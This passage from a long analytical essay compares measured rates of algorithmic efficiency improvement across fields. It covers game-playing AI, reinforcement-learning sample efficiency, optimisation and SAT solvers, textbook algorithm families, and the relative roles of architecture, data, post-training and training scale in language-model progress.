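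A fivefold saving every two months would compound to more than 15,000-fold in a year, which is implausible. The original OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its developers kept changing the network and the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks. The new copy started with the final network and the final rules. Part of the saving therefore comes from avoiding the extra training those changes required, and Hernandez and Brown can't tell how large a part. The ImageNet comparison doesn't have this problem because it counts a single run without such changes for every network.

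Hernandez and Brown put both game results in a "different regime" from vision and translation, since one research group produced each over a short period. A team that has just finished a system knows where it wasted computation and can fix the worst of it quickly, so the next year's savings may be much smaller. Hernandez and Brown point out that a further 3-fold gain in Go and 5-fold gain in Dota over five years would be enough to beat the vision rate. But if no further gains came in those five years, the 8-fold gain in Go would amount to a halving every two years, and the Dota gain to one every 27 months. The game results are consistent with a rate either faster or slower than vision's, so they are weak evidence for either.

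### Learning from fewer samples

Reinforcement learning has a longer record, but of a different quantity, the number of samples a program needs to reach a given score. A sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of a video game together with the program's action and its result. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) chose fixed scores on popular tasks, read the number of samples each program needed from the training curves in published papers, and fitted an exponential to the best result available at each date.

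On a set of 57 Atari games, the number of samples needed to match an older program halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older program set the target. The other tasks involved moving simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker. When the program could read the body's exact position from the simulator, the halving time ranged from 5 to 24 months and averaged 11. When it had only a picture of the body, the halving time ranged from 4 to 9 months and averaged 5. The benchmark for the picture-based tasks dates only from 2018, so their record is short. On the picture-based walker task, the halving time was five months. If that trend continued, a program would reach the target score from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner considers most likely impossible.

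These figures resemble the vision rates, and Dorner calls them comparable. But training computation is the number of samples multiplied by the computation per sample, and many of the improvements reduce the first by increasing the second, for example by storing a program's experience so that it can learn from the same frame many times. In one case that Dorner cites, new settings for an existing Atari program used 32 times as much computation per sample. Settings of this kind cut the samples needed by more than tenfold, but a tenfold cut with 32 times the computation per sample would more than triple the total. Most of the other improvements added far less computation per sample, and the networks behind the Atari record stayed the same size. The halving time for computation is therefore unknown, but it is probably longer than the halving time for samples. Image classification shows a similar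 gap, as GoogLeNet's gain over AlexNet was 11-fold in epochs but only 4.3-fold in computation.

Reinforcement learning researchers also had little reason to limit the number of samples they used, since simulators can easily generate more. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, nearly 48 years of play. Some of the measured gain in sample efficiency may therefore be a one-time effect of researchers starting to pay attention to it. Two of the most sample-efficient Atari results of 2019 used essentially a 2017 algorithm with different settings.

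### Commercial solvers

Linear programming finds the best values for a set of quantities within fixed limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the machines it has. Mixed-integer programming problems are much harder because some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send out. Many old releases of the commercial software that solves these problems still run, so researchers can time old and new releases on the same computer.

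The steadiest long record comes from *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, in which Bixby tested successive releases of two commercial solvers on 1,892 real mixed-integer problems. Hernandez and Brown plotted the results by release date and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of about 680,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold for Moore's law. They warn that Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi, which sells one of the two solvers, and so had an incentive to show large gains. They knew of no related field with faster measured progress over those years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a similar gain of 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015.

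The 680,000-fold gain is very unlikely to have come from directly comparing the oldest and newest software. The tests stopped every run at 30,000 seconds, so the new software would have had to finish in under a twentieth of a second on average. The figure probably comes from multiplying the gains between successive releases. Each release mostly speeds up problems that are hard at the time, not those that already take only a second, so the product can be much larger than the gain on any fixed set of problems.

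Direct comparisons give much smaller gains. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Lodi that compared the 1991 and 2007 releases of CPLEX, the older of the two solvers. The average speed-up was 68-fold, whereas a doubling every 13 months would have given about 28,000-fold. Lodi's figure is too low, because the 1991 release solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit, and how long it would have taken to solve the rest is unknown.

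Koch and colleagues took the fastest solver from around 2001 and the fastest from 2020 for each problem, and ran both on a modern computer. Among problems that both could solve within a day, the newer solvers were 9 times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. This means that solving time on the same hardware halved about every six years for linear programs and every three and a half years for mixed-integer ones. Computers became about 20 times as fast at this work over the same period, so algorithms contributed less than hardware for linear programs and more for mixed-integer ones.

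The 50-fold figure leaves out the most impressive gains. In the 2017 edition of the field's standard collection, the old software could not solve 149 of the 240 problems within a day, while the new software solved those in an average of 104 seconds. Including them in the speed-up requires guessing how long the old software would have needed. The gain across the collection was 37-fold when each failure was counted as one hour and 8,125-fold when it was counted as 100 days. For the same solvers and problems, the halving time is 46 months under the first rule and 18 months under the second. Koch and colleagues recommend reporting the 50-fold gain and the share of newly solvable problems separately.

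Koch and colleagues also describe how individual problems get easier. A problem usually goes from unsolvable to solved through better algorithms. Both algorithms and hardware then make it faster to solve, and once it is easy, nearly all further gains come from hardware. If neural networks follow the same pattern, measured algorithmic progress will be slower when the measurement starts late in a benchmark's life than when it starts early.

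A fast trend can also stop, as it did in linear programming. Gurobi (2017) describes a production-planning model that became 43,500 times as fast to solve by 2003. Grace describes what appears to be the same model and dates the start to 1988, so solving time halved about every 12 months for 15 years. The Gurobi slides report "little progress since 2004".

Mixed-integer solvers are still improving. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts their total speed-up since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, including gains from hardware. Outsiders will find it harder to check future gains, though. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* is the main public comparison of solvers, but the owners of CPLEX and Xpress had their results removed after a dispute in 2018, and Gurobi withdrew in August 2024.

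### Satisfiability, physics and factoring

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated the effects of algorithms and hardware on solving Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. They ran solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999, and solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved, with the range across three solvers in each group.

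| | Old solvers (1996–2003) | New solvers (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 37–73 | 77–106 |
| 2019 computer | 71–93 | 188–195 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new computer, so twenty years of progress in algorithms contributed at least as much as twenty years of progress in hardware. Faster hardware helped some old solvers much more than others. The 1996 solver went from 73 problems solved on the old computer to 76 on the new one, while a 2003 solver went from 37 to 93. Fichte and colleagues say the result may not hold for other problems or solvers. It also depends on their choice of problems, which had to be not too hard for the old solvers or too easy for the new ones.

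In Grace's data from SAT competitions, the time needed to solve problems from industry and problems written by hand fell by about 19% a year between 2007 and 2011, equivalent to halving every 39 months. Solving speed improved more on harder problems, by 9% a year for those that had taken less than a second and 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

Progress in Grace's other domains is harder to convert into a rate of efficiency improvement. Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades, and hardware seems to account for about half of that, as in computer chess. The largest number ever factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Computing power grew ten-thousandfold over the same period, and she can't say how much of the progress in factoring came from better methods.

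In physics, algorithms for simulating magnetic materials reportedly sped up ten-millionfold between 1970 and 1995, while computers sped up a thousandfold. The algorithmic speedup is equivalent to halving the required computation every 13 months for 25 years, but the claim comes from a report that argued for spending on large simulations.

Hardware and algorithms often contribute similar amounts to progress. The blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests this is because there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most need too much computation to test, so each generation of faster computers lets researchers try more of them. If so, the rate of algorithmic progress in a field depends on how much computation its researchers can get, and a field with few chips would improve slowly even if its ideas were good.

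### A survey of 113 algorithm families

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers. To measure progress across computer science, they went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms. A family is all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They included a family if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss, so they did not choose families for their speed of progress.

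Sherry and Thompson measure how many steps a method needs in the worst case as the problem grows. A simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps, and better ways take about n × log₂(n). The better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and 50,000 times fewer for a million. The rate of improvement therefore depends on the size of the problem, and they report it for three sizes. They compare these rates with the growth in measured processor performance between 1978 and 2017.

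| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Halving time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% | about 12 years |
| One million | 30% | 15% | about 5 years |
| One billion | 43% | 28% | just under 3 years |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even for very large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These large gains usually came from switching from a method whose computation grew very rapidly with problem size to one whose computation grew moderately. The median family improved faster than hardware only once problem size reached about a trillion.

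Progress within a family is also irregular. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. For optimal binary search trees, which arrange data so that a computer can find items quickly, two improvements in 1971 reduced the number of steps needed to build the tree from exponential to nearly proportional to the amount of data. No exact method has since done better by this measure. A study of this family would therefore find very rapid progress in the early 1970s and none in any later decade.

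The survey is a limited guide to machine learning because it covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer, whereas training a neural network gives an approximate one. Some families stopped improving because their best method is provably optimal, but nobody has proved that any way of training a neural network is optimal. The share of machine-learning problems with no progress may therefore well be smaller than half. Sherry and Thompson also ignore constant factors in running time, but they found that this made almost no difference in the 65% of families where they could count the steps.

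### Fields without a measured rate

Many fields a forecaster might care about have no measured rate of efficiency improvement in these studies. Grace's records for speech recognition track error rates, not training computation. Dorner wanted to include robotics, where saving samples matters most because real robots are slow and break, but researchers had mostly ignored the existing benchmarks. Of the 31 papers that cited the most popular one, only one reported a result on it. Neither Hernandez and Brown nor Sherry and Thompson measure training efficiency for robots, speech or biological models such as those that predict protein shapes.

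The table puts the measured rates on one scale.

| Field | Period | What fell | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | two months | Training computation | 0.8 |
| Go | one year | Training computation | 4 |
| English–French translation | 2014–2017 | Training computation | 6 |
| Simulated bodies | up to 2020 | Samples | 4–24 |
| Atari games | 2015–2020 | Samples | 10–18 |
| Mixed-integer programs, Bixby | 21 years | Solving time | 13 |
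| SAT competitions | 2007–2011 | Solving time | 39 |
| Mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Solving time | 43 |
| Median textbook family, a million items | decades | Steps | 60 |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Solving time | 76 |

Efficiency doubled every two years or less in all the machine-learning cases, and more slowly in most of the others. Neural networks may be easier to improve than classical algorithms, perhaps because they are newer. The gap could also come from selection, because people measured the popular and visibly successful parts of machine learning, whereas Sherry and Thompson took whatever the textbooks covered. The machine-learning records here are also short, none longer than about five years, and linear programming would have looked very fast too if measured only in the 1990s.

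For a branch of machine learning with a lot of researchers, chips and money, a halving time between six months and two years fits nearly all the evidence, and the vision rate is a sensible middle value. It could still be far off, since Dorner's range for one type of task is 5 to 24 months. The vision rate is too optimistic for a field about which a forecaster knows nothing, and two to four years is a better central guess. That guess matches Grace's finding that algorithms contribute 50% to 100% as much as hardware, and it is still a little faster than the median family in the survey at most problem sizes.

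A forecast for an unmeasured field should also give each plausible rate of progress its own probability, because the spread of rates matters more than the central estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks a field is equally likely to halve its computation every 16 months or not to improve at all. After ten years, the gain is 181-fold in the first case and there is no gain in the second, so the expected gain is about 91-fold. Averaging the two rates would instead give a halving every 32 months and a 13-fold gain. That is about a seventh of the expected gain, and the forecaster does not expect that outcome.

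## What produced the gains in vision and in language

A rate of efficiency improvement measured in one field is a better guide to another if the same kinds of improvement are available in both. Several of the changes that let image classifiers train with less compute also work in language models. But much of the measured gain in language seems to come from better training data, which the ImageNet measurement held fixed, and from extra stages of training that image classifiers never had.

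### Five causes on ImageNet

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to sparsity, batch normalisation, residual connections, better sizing and automated architecture search.

Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections between one layer of a network and the next, which saves arithmetic. A standard convolution combines all the channels, which are the filtered versions of the picture that the previous layer produced. ShuffleNet divides the channels into groups and combines them only within each group. GoogLeNet's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration, and GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, so Hernandez and Brown think sparsity can produce a gain at least that large.

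Batch normalisation rescales each layer's values using their average and spread over the current batch of images. This keeps the values in a workable range and lets training take bigger steps without becoming unstable. With it, a network matched the accuracy of Inception, the design behind GoogLeNet, using a fourteenth of the operations. Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, and the network learned nothing.

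A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction, and very deep networks remain trainable. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use these connections, but Hernandez and Brown don't report how much of the efficiency gain came from them.

Sizing matters because a network that is too big for its target wastes computation. ResNet-50's 2.1-fold gain came from making the network 1.4 times shallower and 1.2 times narrower and lowering the image resolution by a factor of 1.3. The EfficientNet paper reported that resizing depth, width and resolution together could cut computation fivefold or more compared with cruder methods. EfficientNet also used a program to search many possible designs, and the result was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet.

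Multiplying the separate gains overshoots the 44-fold total, since sparsity and batch normalisation alone would give 4.3 × 14, or about 60. Hernandez and Brown instead start from ShuffleNet's 25-fold total, assign a factor of 4.3 to sparsity and leave 5.8 for batch normalisation and residual connections together. Multiplying by 1.8 for architecture search brings the total back to about 44. They ran few ablations (experiments that remove one feature and measure the loss), so this is mostly a way of dividing up a known total.

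The figure for sparsity is the least convincing. GoogLeNet's gain came entirely from needing fewer epochs, not fewer operations per image, and much of it depended on the smoother learning-rate schedule. Sparsity better explains the gain from ShuffleNet, which cut operations per image 5.5-fold.

The list also leaves out the training recipe, although the schedule had such a large effect. Ho and colleagues describe another example from vision, in which Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He modernised its training, including the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters), without changing its size, and the error rate fell by 60%.

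### What carried over to transformers

Most of the five causes have some counterpart in today's language models, but usually in a different form and with a smaller measured gain. The language figures for sparsity and normalisation come from Gundlach and colleagues, and the figure for sizing comes from Ho and colleagues.

| Cause on ImageNet | Gain on ImageNet | Counterpart in language models | Gain in language |
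|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse convolutions | 4.3× | Mixture-of-experts, where each token uses only part of the network | up to 2× |
| Batch normalisation | 14× (to Inception's accuracy) | Layer normalisation, moved to a better place in the network | 1.9× |
| Residual connections | no separate figure | The same connections | no separate figure |
| Better sizing | 2.1× | Better balance between model size and amount of text | 2–4× |
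| Architecture search | 1.8× | None among the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested | none |

Transformers mostly do without convolutions. They have also mostly dropped batch normalisation, and instead rescale the values for each token separately. The general ideas behind both methods survived, so Hernandez and Brown were largely right that the causes of the gains are not specific to images.

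The rate of efficiency gains in vision does not necessarily carry over to other fields. The original transformer of 2017 already had residual connections and layer normalisation, so language models had their main benefit from the start of the transformer era, and later models could only refine them. A general technique raises a field's efficiency once, when the field adopts it. Anyone who starts training robots or protein models with a modern network gets these gains immediately, and will see further halvings in the compute required only if new techniques keep arriving at a similar pace.

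Some algorithmic improvements are still appearing. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists skip connections (a kind of residual connection), a newer form of normalisation and an optimiser called Muon among its changes. METR notes that Muon has since been used to train much larger models, such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

Many of the other changes brought small gains. Gundlach and colleagues measured 17% from a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers), 44% from a better way of encoding each token's position and 67% from replacing the older optimiser that most of the ImageNet runs used. The learning-rate schedule had mattered a lot in vision, but the three common schedules they tested differed by less than 5%. All three decline smoothly, so the test did not include the sudden cuts that delayed the older image classifiers.

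### Two large changes in language

Replacing LSTMs with transformers was a much bigger change. An LSTM passes a running summary from one token to the next, whereas a transformer lets every token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that the switch was worth a 7.2-fold increase in computation, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the total gain they estimate, or nearly two years of progress at their average rate. Gundlach and colleagues find a much larger gain in big training runs.

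The ImageNet results include no change of this kind, because every network that set a record, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, was convolutional. Neural networks displaced older methods in vision in 2012, but Hernandez and Brown start counting from AlexNet and so leave that change out. The language estimates also start in 2012, and they include the comparable change in language. A third field's rate would depend partly on whether its biggest change falls within the measurement period.

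The other large gain came from correcting the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had told developers to spend most of any extra computation on a bigger model. With ten times the computation, their rule gives a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so both should increase about 3.2 times. According to later work cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the error arose because Kaplan's team tested small models, left some parameters out of the count and used an unsuitable warm-up period.

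Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models. Developers can make this correction only once. It had no direct equivalent in ImageNet, because the number of training images never changed.

### The argument that progress is mostly data

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate better text from better use of the same text, so their rate covers both. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for the larger part of the gains. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, despite having an almost identical architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and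 multiple-choice questions.

Millidge also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as Millidge can tell, most of it came from large AI laboratories. This is evidence that the laboratories value data, but it doesn't measure how much computation the data saves. Millidge calls the case "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, using the same amount of computation.

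Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran an experiment of this kind for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest text collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, while the newest came from scrapes of the whole web with much more sophisticated filtering.

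They trained models on combinations of recipes and texts with up to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best model size for each combination and budget. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, rather than by loss. The table shows their results, with halving times converted from the yearly gains.

| Change between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Yearly gain | Halving time |
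|---|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe, same text | 3.7× | 1.24× | 39 months |
| Newer text, same recipe | 12.0× | 1.51× | 20 months |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 18 months |

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar split by a much rougher method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. As a check, Byrnes divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from faster software and 8-fold from better data. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, is fairly open that these factors are guesses that multiply to the right total.

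Epoch AI's 2026 review also suggests that most of the gain might come from better data. Its clearest figure is for distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. A few savings of that size could explain very fast measured progress, although the 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model.

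In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and thinks this would be surprising if progress came mainly from secret training methods. Competitors can collect a model's outputs through its public interface, but not its architecture or settings. The short lag is weak evidence, because methods also spread through published papers and people changing jobs.

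### How far the data argument goes

The main objection to the data argument is that it may not apply to the best-known language estimate. For that estimate, Ho and colleagues scored models by how well they predicted Wikipedia and other fixed texts. Byrnes thinks better training data improves this score only slightly, because text that helps a model pass exams won't necessarily help it predict an encyclopaedia. The two measures gave different rankings in Patel and Han's work, where the recipe from GPT-NeoX did worse than GPT-2's on the tests at the largest budget but better at predicting unseen text.

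Data therefore probably explains much of the rapid progress estimated from benchmark scores, but perhaps little of Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. Scoring Patel and Han's models on the Wikipedia texts would help settle this.

Patel and Han list several reasons why their experiment could understate the value of better models. They chose one representative recipe for each year and did limited tuning. Some techniques help only in larger models or with longer texts. They also think model research contributed mainly by making large amounts of computation usable, since without it large training runs become unstable or run out of memory. Their experiment used only small models, so it didn't capture this contribution.

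They also think data quality may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for mediocre text than small ones do. But their experiment left out synthetic data and paid expert data, two of Millidge's main examples.

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than threefold, though they call this highly uncertain and ran no experiments on it. One large comparison of training text datasets claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, but most of the older web datasets it compared were within a factor of three of each other. A commenter on *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, a LessWrong post, reads Gundlach and colleagues' results as evidence that progress came mostly from algorithms that scale better. The results support a large role for such algorithms but can't rule out a large role for data, because Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the data. The gains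 they account for fall short of Ho and colleagues' total by a factor of 6.5, and they name better data as one possible explanation.

The discussion under Byrnes's post shows how hard it can be to tell the two causes apart. A commenter pointed out that Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model family, matched two 2023 families on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with about a tenth of the computation. They cited this as a large algorithmic gain that did not come from distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much book text. The example seems to favour Byrnes, because the older model was more efficient and its developers had published no obvious method that would explain why.

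Epoch AI's own reservation is that some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. In its review, it therefore gives weight to both better data and scale-dependent algorithms, but doubts that either fully explains the numbers.

### Why equal rates may measure different things

Every run behind the ImageNet result used the same photographs, so better data could not affect it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, however, tracks efficiency gains from better data and better algorithms together.

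Better data also meant something different for language models, which developers trained on general web text and then tested on science, mathematics and coding. Developers could improve the scores a great deal just by making the training text more like the tests. Nobody had this option on ImageNet, because its training photographs already belonged to the same 1,000 categories as its test photographs.

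In Patel and Han's results, the halving time for language is 18 months when gains from better data are included, close to the 16 months for vision. With the text held fixed, as the images are on ImageNet, it is 39 months. If their figures are right, the two rates look similar only because the language rate includes gains from better data, which make up most of it, while the vision rate excludes them.

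Other evidence suggests faster progress on fixed data. The nanoGPT speedrun record has recently halved about every 14 months on fixed text, though partly through faster code. Ho and colleagues' fixed-threshold comparisons gave halving times of 12 and 17 months, but did not fix the text. Patel and Han's estimate of 39 months is the closest to the ImageNet method because it counts operations on fixed text, but it is probably too long because of the small scale and limited tuning. A plausible halving time for language on fixed data is one to three years, a range that includes the vision rate but is too wide to show that the two rates match.

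The rate of improvement in other fields depends mainly on how good their existing data is. A field that already has a large, clean dataset matching its goal should improve at something like the fixed-data rate. A field with poor data might improve much faster for a while, but the vision rate wouldn't help predict how much faster.

### Gains after pre-training

An ImageNet classifier is trained in one stage and tested on the same task, while a modern chatbot goes through several more stages after it has learned to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people approve or that pass automatic checks. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 are trained with extensive reinforcement learning, much of it on problems with checkable answers.

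Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from these later stages. Benchmark scores rise predictably with pre-training computation, so the researchers could estimate how much more of it GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot, would have needed to match o1. On tests of science and competition mathematics, it would have needed on the order of 10 times as much. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, as it did in vision, a gain that size would take almost four and a half years.

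The figure applies to tasks where reasoning helps most, and a reasoning model costs much more to run. Later gains came from both better methods and higher spending on computation. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes a roughly tenfold increase in reasoning computation between o1 and its successor, o3.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. Estimates that cover only pre-training, or that end in 2023, miss most of this change.

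Reinforcement learning also makes data and algorithms harder to separate. Patel describes it as a way of generating data, since the developer uses computation to find solutions that pass a check and then trains the model to produce them. One of Byrnes's commenters instead counts such data as algorithmic progress because a better algorithm produced it, citing AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games against itself. This choice changes how much progress is credited to each cause, but not the total.

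Under either choice, the ImageNet measurement includes nothing comparable to these gains. A forecaster who applies the vision rate to chatbots has to add them separately, and there is little public data for estimating them.

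## Whether the size of a gain depends on scale and on the baseline

Most of the causes of progress described so far have a single multiplier, such as 14-fold for batch normalisation or 7.2-fold for the transformer. One number is enough only if a method saves the same share of computation in small and large training runs. Some methods don't, and a few are worse than their predecessors in small runs but much better in large ones. Two fields could therefore have the same ideas and still show different rates of efficiency improvement if one measured small runs and the other large ones.

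### Methods that win only at large scale

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model might be 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one (a network that uses all its parameters on every token) in a training run of 10^20 FLOP, and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. On a logarithmic graph, a straight line through those two points falls to 1 at about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, below which the dense model is more efficient. A researcher who tried a mixture-of-experts model at 10^18 FLOP would need about 50% more computation than with a dense one and would probably abandon the method.

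In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize for an experiment to measure how much the gains from better chess software depended on faster computers. Chess engines had improved a great deal over twenty years, partly because computers got faster and partly because the software got better. But some of the better software may have been suited to bigger computers, in which case it would have helped little on a machine from 2000. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider found a similar pattern in satisfiability solvers. The new solvers beat the old ones on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, but by a much wider margin on the 2019 one.

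Karpathy ran into the same problem with images when he rebuilt the 1989 network that read handwritten digits. A tiny vision transformer, which treats patches of a picture as tokens, could not match the old convolutional design at that scale. Transformers are now common in much larger vision models, so they probably overtake convolutional networks at some size in between. This was only one small side experiment, and more tuning might have helped the tiny transformer.

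Small tests can also hide benefits unrelated to FLOP. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, where memory was plentiful, and its benefits were not obvious. It became important once models grew too big for the available memory. Josephson's team found that it saved no training computation, so a study that counts only FLOP would miss its benefits at any scale.

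Gains can shrink with scale too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which found that filtering out poor text before training helped less as computation grew, until it was better not to filter at all. If that holds widely, the large gains from better data that Patel and Han measured in small models would overstate the gains in frontier models.

### What small language models show

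Gundlach and colleagues have run the most direct test of scale dependence in language models. In their first ablations, on a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an alternative, retuned the learning rate and measured the computation needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. No single replacement changed the required computation by as much as a factor of two.

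The combined gain was also much smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reverting four components to roughly their 2017 form: the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of each token's position and the learning-rate schedule. The product of the four separate gains is 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. For all the tested changes since the LSTM, including the switch to transformers, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9.

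They explain this by analogy with a car. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than an actual Model T, because the old engine doesn't suit the other parts, so that test would overstate the modern engine's contribution. The separate ImageNet gains also multiply to more than the measured total, so a forecaster who multiplies published improvements will overestimate the rate of progress in either field.

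Other small-scale estimates of progress since the transformer are also modest, though higher than 1.33-fold. Josephson's team added three improvements to a GPT-2-style model of about 165 million parameters and found a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. One of the three, FlashAttention, speeds up the arithmetic without reducing the amount of it, so part of that gain may be in time rather than FLOP. Patel and Han found a similar gain, 3.7-fold, from newer model recipes.

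Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and both transformers at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from each model's loss and fitted a power law to the rest, where C is training computation in FLOP:

| Model | Loss above the floor | Fall in that loss from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) | 19.3% |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) | 18.5% |
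| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) | 14.3% |

The two transformers improve at almost the same pace as computation grows, so the modern one's lead changes little with size. A version trained with an older optimiser also improved at a similar pace. The LSTM improves more slowly and falls further behind as training runs get bigger. Its curve crosses the modern transformer's at about 10^13 FLOP, far below any run in the experiment, and the transformer was already well ahead at every scale Gundlach and colleagues tested.

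The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows as follows:

| Point of comparison | Computation the LSTM needs, relative to the transformer |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor) | 7.9× |
| Loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the floor) | 29× |
| Typical budgets of 2017 | about 77× |
| Typical budgets of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) | about 1,300× |

The last two rows come from extrapolating the fitted curves. The figure of 1,300 comes from comparing the LSTM with a transformer that has a good balance between model size and amount of training text. Many developers before 2022 may have sized their transformers by the advice of Kaplan and colleagues instead, which gives a figure of 352.

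### Rebuilding the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues use these curves to estimate how much language-model training improved between 2012 and 2023. At 2023 budgets, the switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352-fold, the correction to the sizing advice 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, which multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

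Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain for the same period, but the two estimates imply similar rates. Over 11 years, a 3,360-fold gain is a halving about every 11 months, and a 22,000-fold gain is a halving about every nine. The estimates differ more on whether the passage of time or the growth of budgets produced most of the gain.

The gain from the sizing correction varies with scale in a more unusual way than the transformer's, since it shrinks to nothing and then grows again. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute saved by following DeepMind's 2022 advice instead of the 2020 advice. It gives a saving of about 2.6-fold at 10^16 FLOP, nothing at 10^19, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. The two recommendations agree at around the scale that Kaplan's team studied and diverge on either side. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would therefore have shown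 no gain from the correction, although at the scale of a large commercial model it saves more than most of the other improvements combined.

Efficiency improves more slowly when the computation budget is held fixed. Forethought, using an earlier version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold on historical budgets and 155-fold on a constant budget of 10^18 FLOP. The computation needed halves about every seven months on historical budgets and every 13 months on the constant one. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so someone who already used transformers in 2017 and never increased the budget would have seen very little progress.

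### The same models, two baselines

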